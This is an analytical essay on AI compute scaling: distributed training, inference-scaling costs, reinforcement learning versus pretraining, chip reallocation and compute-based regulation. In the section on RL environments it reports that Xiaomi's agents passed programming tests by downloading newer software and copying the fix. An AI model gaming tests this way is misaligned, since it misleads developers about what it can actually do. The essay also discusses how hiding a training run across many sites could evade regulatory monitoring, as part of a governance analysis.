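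Later work suggests that the limit is further away. Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?*, found that the critical batch size depends mainly on the amount of training data. Sparse models call for more data per active parameter, so they should tolerate larger batches. Charles and colleagues also found that DiLoCo works best with larger batches than ordinary training does. Both results come from models far below the frontier, so they don't show how much further away the limit is.

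### What this means for monitoring

Outsiders can find a single gigawatt site from satellite images, construction permits and its power supply. Spreading a training run over several sites makes it harder to judge the model's size from the size of any one building, though how much this matters depends on the run.

If a developer divided Nesov's 3 GW frontier run among 30 sites, each would still draw 100 MW, as much as a large industrial plant, so monitors could find them. But monitors would have trouble telling whether the sites were training one model together or doing unrelated work. With DiLoCo, even the traffic between the sites might not reveal this, because a few terabits per second could pass for ordinary cloud traffic.

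Smaller runs are much easier to hide. EU law presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. About 1,600 H100s running at 40% of peak 8-bit speed could do that much computation in three months. If they were divided among ten sites, each site would have 160 chips drawing about 240 kW, which would fit unnoticed in an ordinary data centre.

A rule that applies only to sites above a certain size would therefore miss some training runs that a rule based on total training computation would cover. Regulators could instead use sales records and cloud contracts to count all the chips a company owns or rents, wherever they are. To check compliance with a limit on training, they would also need the companies' records of which sites were working together.

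## More computation at run time

A user can get better results from a model without changing it by letting it do more computation on each task, which researchers call inference scaling. Unlike using shorter numbers or sparser models, inference scaling has no obvious technical limit. Its economic limits are what a person would charge for the same work and the number of chips available to run everyone's tasks.

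### Ways to spend more

There are several ways to spend the extra computation, and most real systems mix them.

- Longer reasoning: the model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and can notice a mistake and try another approach. Extra steps did little for early models, until reinforcement learning taught later ones to use them well.
- Many attempts: the model tries the task repeatedly, and a test, a grader or a vote selects one result.
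- Search: the system scores partial solutions and continues only the promising ones, so it doesn't pay to finish attempts that began badly.
- Teams of agents: one copy of the model splits up the task, gives the parts to other copies and assembles their work.

Longer reasoning takes more time as well as more money, whereas separate attempts can run in parallel. Either can make up for a smaller model, within limits. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Position*, a paper on AI governance. Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model, performed about as well as OpenAI's larger o3-mini when it used a method that repeatedly combines candidate solutions.

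### Why equal gains cost ten times more

Accuracy tends to rise with the logarithm of the number of tokens, and repeated attempts show how this can happen. If each attempt at a task succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each independent attempt at a task succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds stays low until n approaches 1/p and then climbs quickly. But a benchmark contains tasks of many difficulties. If their values of p are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 1 down to 1 in 100,000, each tenfold increase in attempts brings roughly another fifth of the tasks within reach. With a perfect checker, the average score is 25% for 10 attempts, 45% for 100 and 65% for 1,000.

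Longer reasoning produces similar curves, which makes them hard to interpret. The philosopher Toby Ord discusses this problem in *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart*, an essay for the research organisation Forethought. The curves are S-shaped over a wide enough range, but most of the gain comes in the middle, where they look straight on a logarithmic axis. Ord guesses that o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, does better than brute-force repetition, though the published chart isn't enough to prove it.

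That chart gives usable numbers for an example. On AIME, a mathematics contest, 100 times more computation per question raised o1's accuracy from about 20% to about 80%, or 30 points for each factor of ten. The chart's axis has no units, so the starting price of one cent here is invented:

| Tokens used | Accuracy | Cost per question | Extra cost of the last 30 points | Cost per correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
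| 1x | 20% | 1 cent | – | 5 cents |
| 10x | 50% | 10 cents | 9 cents | 20 cents |
| 100x | 80% | $1 | 90 cents | $1.25 |

Another 30 points would cost an extra $9 if the line stayed straight, but it can't, because accuracy stops at 100%.

### When nothing can check the answers

Extra attempts help only if something can pick out the good ones. Proof checkers do this very well for mathematics, and tests do it fairly well for software. Business plans and legal opinions often have no comparable check.

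Taking a vote among a model's answers is not a substitute for checking them. If a model gives the right answer 30% of the time and the same wrong answer 50% of the time, more votes make the wrong answer more likely to win. Errors in grading also limit what more attempts can achieve. Suppose that 1% of attempts are right, and that the grader accepts every right answer and 5% of the wrong ones. A thousand attempts then yield 10 right answers and about 50 wrong ones that pass. An answer picked at random from those that pass will be right about one time in six, and the odds would be the same with a million attempts.

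METR (2026), a research group that measures what AI agents can do, saw selection fail in this way. It asked agents to speed up the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, starting from a record of 85.56 seconds. Training times vary from run to run, so an agent that tries many changes and keeps the best result will keep some that did well only by chance. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 both seemed to make progress, but when METR tested their final programs again, neither was faster than the original. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 made real improvements, though smaller than those in their raw scores. An agent can avoid the problem by repeating its measurements, but this uses some of the extra budget.

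### How much of recent progress came from longer reasoning?

In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (2025), Ord tried to separate two effects of training models to reason. The training might make a model perform better with the same number of tokens, or it might let the model make good use of more tokens. Only the second requires paying for extra tokens every time someone uses the model.

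Ord compared Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7, a reasoning model, with the October 2024 version of Sonnet 3.5, which he assumed was its starting point. He drew a line through Sonnet 3.7's scores at different reasoning lengths to estimate its score with only as many tokens as Sonnet 3.5 used. The difference between that estimate and Sonnet 3.5's score is the gain at equal length, and the rest of the improvement comes from longer reasoning.

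| Benchmark | Gain at equal length | Gain from more tokens | Share from more tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

On the MATH problems, the longest reasoning used about 30 times as many tokens as the older model. Researchers at Epoch AI had earlier estimated the split at about half and half by testing the new model with its reasoning mode off. Even with reasoning off, though, the new model wrote answers about twice as long, a flaw in the comparison that Ord's method corrects for.

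The data cover one pair of models from one company, and the straight line probably exaggerates the share for OTIS Mock AIME, where scores come close to the limits of the scale. The credit is also hard to divide between training and tokens. The older model probably could not have used 30 times as many tokens productively, so most of the gain needed both. Ord's figures are better read as the share of the improvement that users have to keep paying for.

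Ord also wrote in his essay that the growth of pretraining had stalled. A commenter who drew on Nesov's work replied that it had only paused. GPT-4.5 used closer to 10 times GPT-4's computation than 100 times, and a step as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 had to wait for data centres due between 2028 and 2030. Ord answered that he didn't dispute the scaling laws, but thought that the training computation of leading models now grew less than 3x a year, down from more than 10x, and that each further tenfold increase brought less practical benefit. Nesov's estimates put the leading models of 2026 at roughly 60 times GPT-4's computation. These estimates fit a slowdown but not a stall, and they don't show how useful the extra computation was.

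### Are agents getting more expensive than people?

Ord's second essay, *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (2025), examines the cost of reaching METR's time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Ord divided the cost of reaching a given horizon by its length to get an hourly rate, which he compared with about $120 for a human software engineer. At their most economical, the models ranged from 40 cents an hour for Grok 4 and Sonnet 3.5 to $40 for OpenAI's o3. They cost far more near their limits. GPT-5's rate rose from $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks to $120 on two-hour tasks, and o3's reached $350. Ord warned that the OpenAI prices were estimates and probably too high.

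Spending on run-time computation could rise simply because AI systems are doing larger tasks. *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, proposes counting something as inference scaling only when the cost rises as a share of what a person would charge. An agent that does twice the work for twice the money hasn't used up a one-time gain, but one that goes from 3% of the human price to 100% has, because few customers will pay much more than that. Redwood Research suspected that most progress in 2025 did not depend on raising this share, but illustrated the argument with invented data.

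A later reanalysis of METR's results used real data and found that successful runs on tasks near each model's time horizon had a median cost of roughly 3% of the human price, with no upward trend in newer models. GPT-5's successes on tasks of one to two hours had a median cost of $1.29. Ord's rates were much higher because a model's horizon depends partly on its successes at much longer tasks. In effect, he divided the budget for a four-hour task by a horizon of about an hour and a half. The reanalysis is biased toward low costs, since models tend to succeed on the cheaper tasks of any given length, but it is still the better guide to what a working agent costs.

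### Prices and budgets in 2026

Inference scaling also looks less burdensome over time, because any fixed level of performance soon gets cheaper. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), a reply to Ord, gives an example from FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems. In April 2025, o4-mini needed 43 million tokens to solve about 27% of them. By December, GPT-5.2 needed 5 million tokens for the same result, at about a third of the cost. The reply estimates that the cost of a given level of performance generally falls 5x to 10x a year. Roodman's *The plunging price of thought* (2026) measured this fall on five benchmarks and found it was faster, at about 47% a quarter, or 13x a year.

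Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, collected 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models. The price of using the same model fell by about 10% a year, and the price adjusted for quality fell by about 52%. But the cost of a completed task stopped falling, because reasoning models increased their token use faster than token prices dropped. The quality-adjusted rate depends heavily on the choice of benchmarks. Leaving out those whose answers may have leaked into training data changed the annual rate by 0.49 log points, two-thirds of the 0.73 that Zhu reports. Zhu's finding on tasks is still compatible with Roodman's, because customers can pay far less for last year's performance, but those who move to newer models have been spending the savings on longer reasoning.

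Larger budgets don't always produce larger gains. METR compares agents with people by their expenditure horizon, the budget at which a human expert would achieve as much as the agent. Below that budget, the agent achieves more for the same money. In the NanoGPT contest, METR estimated that each 1% improvement takes roughly $2,500 of human labour, and the agents' expenditure horizons were between $0 and $3,000. Even if an agent beats a person at $1,000, running it twice doesn't double the gain. METR's explanation is that agents can find only some kinds of improvement, and a second run has fewer of those left to find. The test setup wasted money on experiments, but METR doubts that a better one would have raised the agents' maximum speed-up much.

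### How much remains

For a single user, the price of having a person do the same work roughly limits how much is worth spending on computation at run time. At 3% of that price, a user could spend about 33 times as much before a person became the cheaper choice. Ord's hourly rates imply that spending could rise 300-fold for Grok 4 at its most economical, but not at all for GPT-5 at two hours. A customer may pay above the human rate for speed, or for a result that no available person could produce. *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series* raises the possibility that a $100,000 query might solve an open research problem where a $100 query would make no progress. But where the NanoGPT results are typical, an agent stops making progress long before its budget runs out.

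How much time this 33x saves depends on the task. If the cost of a given benchmark score falls 13x a year, paying 33 times as much buys that score about 16 months early. Extra spending may be a poorer substitute for a better model on long, hard tasks. Redwood Research suggests that in fields where answers are easy to check, 8 times the computation might double the length of task a model can handle. On that assumption, 33 times the computation would let a model handle tasks about 3.2 times as long. METR's time horizons have recently doubled about every three months, so new models would reach that length in about five months without the extra spending.

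The supply of chips limits how much computation the world as a whole can use. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, estimates that this supply has grown about 3.3x a year since 2022. The capacity to run agents has recently grown faster than raw computation. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, reports the 4.6x increase. If the number of tasks stayed the same, supplying 33 times as much computation per task would take 27 months at the faster rate and 35 months at the slower one. But the number of tasks is also rising, and Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, found that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than supply.

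Companies could immediately gain some capacity by moving chips from training to inference. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) uses 20% as a conservative guess for the share of computation that serves paying customers. Even if that is right, using every chip to serve customers would multiply supply by only five, and all training would have to stop.

### Sudden for one user, gradual for the world

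A user with money can get this gain almost immediately, in the next answer, by choosing a higher reasoning setting or starting a thousand agents instead of one. None of the hardware gains can come as quickly. Nobody has to train a model, design a chip or build a data centre first.

Not everyone can take this step at once. Memory shipped from 2025 to 2027 could run between 33 and 171 million agents at a time on the leading models, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. A user who runs a thousand agents would use at most one part in 33,000 of that capacity, too little for anyone else to notice. But if each of the roughly 100 million knowledge workers in the United States wanted a team of 100, there would be enough memory for fewer than two in every hundred workers. Models that need less memory per agent would help, and Li and Bye estimate that the same hardware could run about 1.9 billion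 agents on DeepSeek V4 Pro.

If many users tried to use more computation per task at the same time, prices or waiting times would rise until some of them gave up. Average computation per task can therefore grow only as fast as efficiency and the supply of chips allow, but a government, large company or criminal group with enough money can use far more than the average within an afternoon. Outsiders would be unlikely to notice, though the company that runs the model could see the surge in its records.

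### Rules that count only training

Several laws use training computation to determine which models are regulated. Article 51 of the EU's AI Act sets a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, and providers of models above it must normally assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. A United States executive order set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP until President Trump revoked it, and California's AI safety law combines a computation threshold with one for company revenue, as GovAI's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance Technical Report* describes.

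Nothing a user does at run time changes which side of these thresholds a model falls on. Nemotron 3 Ultra's pretraining took about 6.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below the EU threshold. By the usual rule of two FLOP per active parameter per token, a task on which it wrote ten million tokens would add about 10¹⁸ FLOP, a ten-millionth of the threshold. Even if a law counted run-time computation towards the training total, such a task would barely change that total, although it might use a thousand times the normal amount of run-time computation.

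*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) was an early statement of this criticism. Regulators liked training computation as a measure because it was scarce, easy to track and a fair predictor of capability, and because it confined the rules to a few rich companies. Caputo argued that reasoning models weaken all of these advantages, and that the EU AI Act's reference to cumulative training computation would have to be read very broadly to cover these models. The Act also lets the European Commission designate a model based on its capabilities, regardless of how much computation its training used. Caputo expected the FLOP threshold to matter more in practice, because officials can't evaluate every model and need a simple cutoff.

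Caputo's case rested partly on reports that pretraining was reaching its limits, and Nesov's estimates of continued growth weaken that part. The loophole exists whether or not pretraining keeps growing. The largest models will still cross the threshold, but to the extent that extra computation at run time closes the gap, a model below the threshold can do what only models above it could do before. Goemans and colleagues report that DeepSeek-V3.2 beat Google's generally stronger Gemini 3 on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. DeepSeek's model has open weights, so a user can run it privately and remove its safeguards without a provider monitoring its use.

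Goemans and colleagues describe three sources of progress outside the base model, one of which is run-time computation. Another is the software built around a model, such as tools and instructions for coordinating agents. Google's Big Sleep, for example, combined a language model with a code browser and a debugger, and found a previously unknown security flaw. Such software is cheap compared with pretraining, and anyone can copy it once its design is public. The third is restricted material that the model's developer never had, such as classified data. Goemans and colleagues cite research in which specialised data improved performance as much as a 1,000-fold increase in training computation.

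They want to keep rules for models and concede that better base models may remain the main source of progress. They propose adding checks at other points, such as monitoring after release and rules for the cloud companies that rent out chips. Cloud rules would also apply to open models, except where users own enough chips to run them.

Goemans and colleagues also favour safety tests that measure what someone with a given budget could get from a model in a given time, rather than the most the model could ever do. A test at 100 times the usual budget would come closer to what a rich attacker could do now. If costs keep falling 13-fold a year, it would also give about 21 months' warning of what ordinary users will be able to afford with newer models.

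## Reinforcement learning at the scale of pretraining

Language models make good use of long reasoning because developers train them to, in a reinforcement learning stage that follows pretraining. For the first reasoning models, in 2024, this stage added only about 1% to the cost of training, so developers could expand it many times over before the total rose much. By mid-2025, at least one company seemed to be using as much computation for it as for pretraining. Expanding the stage further from that point would raise the total substantially, so this catch-up can happen only once.

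### Attempts, grades and updates

Pretraining teaches a model to imitate text. In reinforcement learning (RL) with verifiable rewards, the model practises tasks that a program can grade, such as mathematics problems with known answers or programming tasks with automatic tests. Each training step has three parts:

1. The model makes several attempts at each task, with some randomness so that the attempts differ.
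2. The grader gives each attempt a reward, usually 1 for success and 0 for failure.
3. The training software compares each reward with the average for the same task. It then adjusts the model's weights to make the better attempts more likely and the worse ones less likely.

In GRPO, a widely used version, the adjustment depends on each attempt's advantage,

A = (r − r̄) / σ

where r is the attempt's reward, and r̄ and σ are the average and standard deviation of the rewards for that task. If 4 of 16 attempts succeed, r̄ is 0.25 and σ is 0.43, so each success has an advantage of +1.7 and each failure −0.6. If all 16 fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task, as Cai, Fang and colleagues point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026). The same happens if all 16 succeed. Developers therefore need tasks of the right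 difficulty, and harder ones as the model improves.

### The arithmetic of catching up

Suppose pretraining costs 1 unit and RL costs k units. Multiplying the cost of RL by g multiplies the total cost by (1 + gk) / (1 + k). The table shows the effect of successive tenfold increases in the cost of RL.

| RL as a share of pretraining | Increase in RL | Increase in total cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1% to 10% | 10x | 1.09x |
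| 10% to 100% | 10x | 1.8x |
| 100% to 1,000% | 10x | 5.5x |
| 1,000% to 10,000% | 10x | 9.2x |

Together, the increases in the first two rows multiply RL computation by 100 while slightly less than doubling total computation. If RL's share had stayed constant while total computation grew 3.55x a year, the same increase would have taken more than three and a half years. Once RL and pretraining use equal amounts of computation, RL can at most double within a fixed budget, and only if the developer gives up pretraining altogether.

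Ord's *How Well Does RL Scale?* (October 2025) estimated that RL computation had grown roughly a millionfold while the total cost of training had at most doubled. The millionfold increase must be measured from well before the finished version of o1, because RL that uses 1% as much computation as pretraining needs only a 100-fold increase to match it. A chart from xAI's launch of Grok 4 in July 2025 suggested that the company's RL computation had already matched its pretraining computation. Ord thought that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were close behind, and that after one more tenfold increase, RL could no longer grow with little effect on the total cost of training.

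Ord also expected growth beyond that point to bring little benefit. On OpenAI's charts for o1, 100 times more RL raised the AIME score from about 33% to 66%, a slope half as steep as on the chart for run-time computation. By Ord's rough conversion, a millionfold increase in RL is equivalent to a hundredfold increase in pretraining. A tenfold increase in RL would then be equivalent to a 2.2x increase in pretraining, or about 7 months of growth at 3.55x a year.

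That conversion rests on little data, as Epoch AI objected, and RL has probably become more efficient since o1 and o3. A commenter on *How Well Does RL Scale?* suggested that returns are poor partly because attempts get longer as training proceeds, but each earns only one reward. The commenter expected better data to narrow the gap and guessed that RL needs 1.5 to 2 times as many orders of magnitude of compute as pretraining for the same gain, whereas Ord's figures imply three times. If that guess is right, a tenfold increase in RL compute is worth 11 to 15 months.

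### How much room developers have used

*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, by Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), reports that DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early experimental reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, used 100,000 GPU-hours of RL, equal to 3.75% of the computation used to pretrain it.

The most detailed public account from 2026 is *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a technical report by the Chinese company Xiaomi. The larger of the two models it describes has 42 billion active parameters and was trained on 30 trillion tokens, so its pretraining took about 7.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. At $2 an hour for H100 chips running at 40% of their peak speed, pretraining would cost about $10 million in 16-bit arithmetic or $5 million in 8-bit. Xiaomi spent $2.6 million on RL, between a quarter and a half of the estimated pretraining cost.

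The ratio would be lower, perhaps much lower, in FLOP. Xiaomi published a timeline for 30 steps of the run, which processed about 100 billion tokens in all, compared with 30 trillion in pretraining. RL also uses chips less efficiently. Epoch AI assumes that chips reach 5–20% of peak speed in RL and 15–35% in pretraining. Money and chip time are better measures here because they determine how much more a developer can afford.

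*Post-Training Is the Moat* (Digital Applied, 2026) reports that the software company Cursor disclosed using more computation for RL on its Composer 1.5 model than for pretraining the base model. This claim needs better support because the article comes from a marketing firm.

| Model | RL relative to pretraining | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 3.75% | GPU-hours |
| Grok 4 | About 100% | xAI's launch chart |
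| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 25–50% | Reported RL cost, estimated pretraining cost |
| Composer 1.5 | Over 100% | Second-hand report |

None of these figures covers the 2026 models of OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. Ord believed that in late 2025 these companies were close to using as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. If he was right, they have probably used most of the remaining one-time gain since then.

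An equal split of compute between pretraining and reinforcement learning (RL) is a convenient marker, not necessarily the best division. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) found that the best RL share for a 20-million-parameter model rose from 5% to 32% as the compute budget grew. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026), a theoretical study, found that the best RL share first rises with the budget and then falls, and that pretraining always gets the largest share. Both papers concern systems far smaller than commercial models.

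Nesov argued in a comment on Ord's essay that some skills can be learned only through practice, since ordinary text doesn't teach them. Even if 5% were the best RL share for skills that either pretraining or RL can teach, developers might devote 70% of their computation to RL to teach the skills that require practice. But raising RL's share of a fixed budget from 50% to 70% increases the computation spent on RL by only 1.4x.

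### Does RL create abilities or draw them out?

RL could stop improving models well before the money runs out if it only makes them more reliable at things they could already do. Researchers test this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. For example, a base model that solves each of ten problems 5% of the time scores 5% with one attempt and almost 100% with 256. If training raises six of the problems to 90% and drops the other four to zero, the scores become 54% and 60%, so the trained model is far more useful even though it can solve fewer problems.

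Yue, Chen and colleagues reported this pattern in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025). They tested models of 7 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics, programming and problems with images. The trained models solved more problems when allowed few attempts at each, but the base models solved more when allowed many. Of the 30 problems in the two 2024 AIME contests, one base model solved 23 at least once. Its trained version solved 19, all among those 23. The researchers checked some of the reasoning by hand and found that lucky guesses did not explain the result.

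They also followed one 7-billion-parameter model through 450 steps of training on 2,000 problems:

| Steps | 1 attempt, training problems | 256 attempts, training problems | 1 attempt, new problems | 256 attempts, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

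In *Slowdown After 2028*, Nesov puts the crossover at 8 to 400 attempts, depending on the benchmark. Different training methods barely changed it, and longer training lowered it slightly. Nesov worries that the base model's score at the crossover might be an upper bound on what any amount of RL could achieve. He also cites an experiment in which training on just 1,000 worked examples brought a model close to RL-trained ones, which suggests that the model already had much of the ability.

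In the table, the one-attempt score rose by 16 points on the training problems from step 150 to step 450, but by only 3 on new ones. The model was mostly memorizing its 2,000 problems, so the run is weak evidence about training on a large and varied collection. Yue and colleagues themselves suggested that longer training and tasks with many rounds of interaction might give different results.

A later study of prolonged RL, by Liu and colleagues in 2025, reported that the training expanded the set of problems a model could solve, most of all where the starting model was weak. *AuXSpec* (2026) cites that study and describes a 27-billion-parameter model that writes formal specifications for programs. Within 256 attempts, the RL-trained version solved 96.3% of about 300 problems and its starting model solved 85.7%. The trained version solved 33 problems that the starting model didn't, and the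 starting model solved 1 that the trained version didn't. The gap had narrowed from 13.0 points at 128 attempts to 10.6 at 256, so the starting model was still catching up. The starting model had already had some fine-tuning, so the comparison isn't with a raw base model.

Cai and colleagues overcame the zero-advantage problem with a small amount of help from a stronger model. They found problems at the edge of each model's ability, trained the model on a few worked solutions to those problems, and then continued with RL. After three rounds, pass@256 rose by an average of 9.8 points across five models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, whereas plain RL lowered it by 0.5 points. The new ideas came from the stronger model, so the result supports Yue and colleagues' finding about plain RL while showing that a small amount of help can overcome the limitation.

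The distinction between drawing out existing skills and teaching new ones matters less for long tasks. If a task has 20 steps and a model gets each one right 10% of the time, it completes the task about once in 10²⁰ tries, which makes repeated attempts impractical. Training that raised the success rate on each step to 90% would give the model a 12% chance of completing the whole task, even if the training only drew out existing skills.

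### Scaling curves

Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours measuring how RL improves with computation. The pass rate R follows an S-shaped curve,

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)ᴮ)

where C is the computation used, R₀ the starting pass rate, A the ceiling, M the computation that yields half the gain and B the steepness. If B is 1, the model has 50% of the possible gain at M, 91% at 10M and 99% at 100M. Another tenfold increase would then add almost nothing.

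The curve, when fitted to the first half of a 100,000-GPU-hour run on an 8-billion-parameter model, closely predicted the second half. But the formula assumes a fixed model and fixed training data, and the ceiling, A, moves when developers change the method. Calculating the model's final layer in 32-bit precision raised A from 0.52 to 0.61, and larger models reached higher ceilings. A flattening curve therefore shows that one combination of model, method and tasks is nearly exhausted, but not that RL as a whole is.

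### One boost or a continuing source?

Nesov regards the expansion of RL between 2025 and 2027 as a one-time boost. On this view, METR's time horizons grew faster while RL was catching up with pretraining. Once RL has caught up, the time horizons return to their earlier growth rate, and the lasting effect is to bring the older trend forward by less than a year.

The first argument against this view concerns new environments, the simulated workplaces and graded tasks in which models practise. Nesov himself expects better environments to matter more than further increases in RL's share. Xiaomi's mix was 68% programming, and the rest covered design, office tools, computer security and following long contexts. Its larger model's score on DeepSWE, a test of long programming tasks, rose from 58.4% to 72.6% during RL. In a separate experiment, the model's scores also rose from about 50% to 66% with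 three agent programs it had not trained with, so it had learned more than the quirks of its training software.

But each new environment takes work. Xiaomi's agents sometimes passed a programming test by downloading a newer version of the software and copying the fix. The company had another agent search for such loopholes, closed them, and repeated the process until the agent found none. The work this takes makes a sudden jump in capability from new environments less likely, though AI can take over more of it.

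RL can teach a model more with longer tasks, but it uses more tokens for each piece of feedback. Attempts in Xiaomi's run averaged 110,000 to 150,000 tokens, and a simple test returns only one pass or fail for the whole attempt. Xiaomi got more feedback from each attempt by having a grading model compare attempts and rank the successful ones. In a smaller trial without this grading, attempts quickly grew longer and progress became hard to sustain. With grading, pass rates kept rising through step 52. Grading accounted for about 13% of the main run's cost.

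The mathematics results of 2026 also count against a tight limit. Retraction Watch reported in October 2026 that OpenAI had posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026), the model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. It therefore solved or made progress on about 9% of these research problems, far beyond anything the small models in the pass@k studies could do. But the results don't show how much of this came from RL rather than from a better base model or more computation at run time. Similar progress may not follow in fields where answers are harder to check.

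### What remains, and signs that it is spent

A leading developer can probably increase RL at most fourfold before it costs as much as pretraining, and may have no room left. The fourfold figure assumes that RL costs a quarter as much as pretraining, as it may have at Xiaomi. By Ord's conversion, a fourfold increase in RL is equivalent to a 1.6x increase in pretraining computation, or about 4 months of growth at 3.55x a year and 16 months at 1.4x. The commenter's more optimistic guess gives 7 to 9 months at the faster rate.

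This remainder could arrive between pretraining runs, because developers can apply RL to a model they already have. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* attributes 18 months of progress at OpenAI to further training of the same base model, GPT-4o. Nesov thinks that o3 probably had a newer base, which would mean that pretraining accounts for some of the progress. Scaling up RL still takes time. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* suggests that OpenAI could have trained GPT-5 for longer but released it sooner because of competition.

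The clearest sign that the catch-up is over would be developers reporting that RL computation grew no faster than total training computation from one generation of models to the next, but few companies publish those figures. Outsiders can watch METR's time horizons for a return to the slower trend, although larger pretraining runs could hide the slowdown for a year or more.

Only experiments could show that the method itself was exhausted. Researchers would need to give a strong model new environments and much more RL, and find that it improved little on tasks outside its training, even when allowed hundreds of attempts at each one.

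## Chips already owned, chips still to be bought

Expanding any stage of training takes chips. A company can get more work out of the chips it already controls within weeks, and it can rent more from other companies within months. Increasing the world's supply takes years, because someone has to build data centres and eventually chip factories.

### Idle chips and slow programs

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), a proposal from a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, gives an illustrative breakdown of a leading AI company's chips in which 7% are idle. These include spares for replacing failed chips, machines that are down and new racks that haven't started work. Using all of them would give 1/0.93, or 1.08x, the computation, which equals less than a month of growth at 3.55x a year. But the company couldn't use them all, because long training runs need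 spares.

More can also be gained from chips that are already working. Nesov assumes that training reaches 40% of peak speed, so the largest possible gain is 1/0.4 = 2.5x, or about 9 months of growth. But even well-tuned programs reach only around 50%, and going from 40% to 50% is a gain of 1.25x, or about two months. RL probably has more room to improve, since it may reach only 5–20% of peak. If a company divides its chip time equally between pretraining and RL and then makes its RL twice as fast, the same work takes 75% of the time, a gain of 1.33x.

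This gain partly overlaps with the gain from shorter numbers. Suppose a program runs at 40% of a chip's 8-bit peak, and its developer switches to 4-bit numbers, which double the peak but make the program only 1.1 times as fast. The program now runs at 22% of peak, and the maximum speedup from better utilisation has risen from 2.5x to 4.5x. That increase is the part of the 4-bit gain that the developer failed to get, so anyone who counts both gains in full counts it twice.

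A developer can also extend a training run. In *Slowdown After 2028*, Nesov assumed runs of three and a half months, and he expects them to lengthen once hardware improves more slowly. A seven-month run would double the computation used to train a model but delay the model by three and a half months. While computation grows 3.55x a year, it doubles every 6.6 months, so the delay cancels about half the gain. If growth slows to 1.4x a year, doubling takes two years and the delay hardly matters.

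### Who gets the chips

Larsen and Dean's example also shows how a company might divide its chips between research and customers, and how the division would change under their proposal:

| Use | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Research that makes AI more capable | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Customer work that also feeds into training | 2% | 1% |
| Checking customers' use for misuse | 4% | 11% |
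| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

These percentages are hypothetical, but one of them looks realistic. In the "before" column, other research takes 6% of all research computation. Anthropic estimated in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that safety work took about 6% of its own research computation from 13 to 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026).

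If this company moved all the chips that serve its customers into capability research, the research would have (64 + 19)/64, or about 1.3 times, as much computation. That gain is small, equal to two and a half months of growth, because research already has most of the chips. The company would also lose the revenue that pays for its chips.

A company could put more computation into one large training run by shifting chips to it from experiments. Epoch AI expected, in an essay on lead times, that leading companies could still increase training computation 5x a year for another one or two years by giving training a larger share of their chips. OpenAI's stock of computation was growing about 2.2x a year at the time, so training's share would have to rise by a factor of 5/2.2, or about 2.3, over one year and about 5.2 over two. For that to be possible, large runs must have started with at most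 about 44% of the chips, or about 19% if the increase was to last two years. Companies may have made much of this shift by now.

The cost is slower progress in methods. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt in which

software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research computation)^0.45

Halving the chips used for experiments, while keeping the same researchers, would slow software progress by 27%. A company could accept this slowdown for a few months to finish an important model, but the next model would benefit from fewer new ideas.

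### Disclosure and a cap

Larsen and Dean propose that AI companies publish breakdowns like the one above and then limit the share that goes to capability research. Each company would log every job with its user, chip type and chip-hours, and convert hours on different chips to a common unit. AI classifiers and human reviewers would sort the jobs. Any job that made AI more capable would count as capability research, even if it also improved safety.

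In the version on the proposal's website, Dean and Larsen (2026) suggest a report every two weeks, verified by an outside auditor. Each report would describe a random sample of perhaps 30 projects that the company had classed as other research. The reports would at first be part of the safety framework that California law requires, and would later move to financial filings or regulations that penalize false statements.

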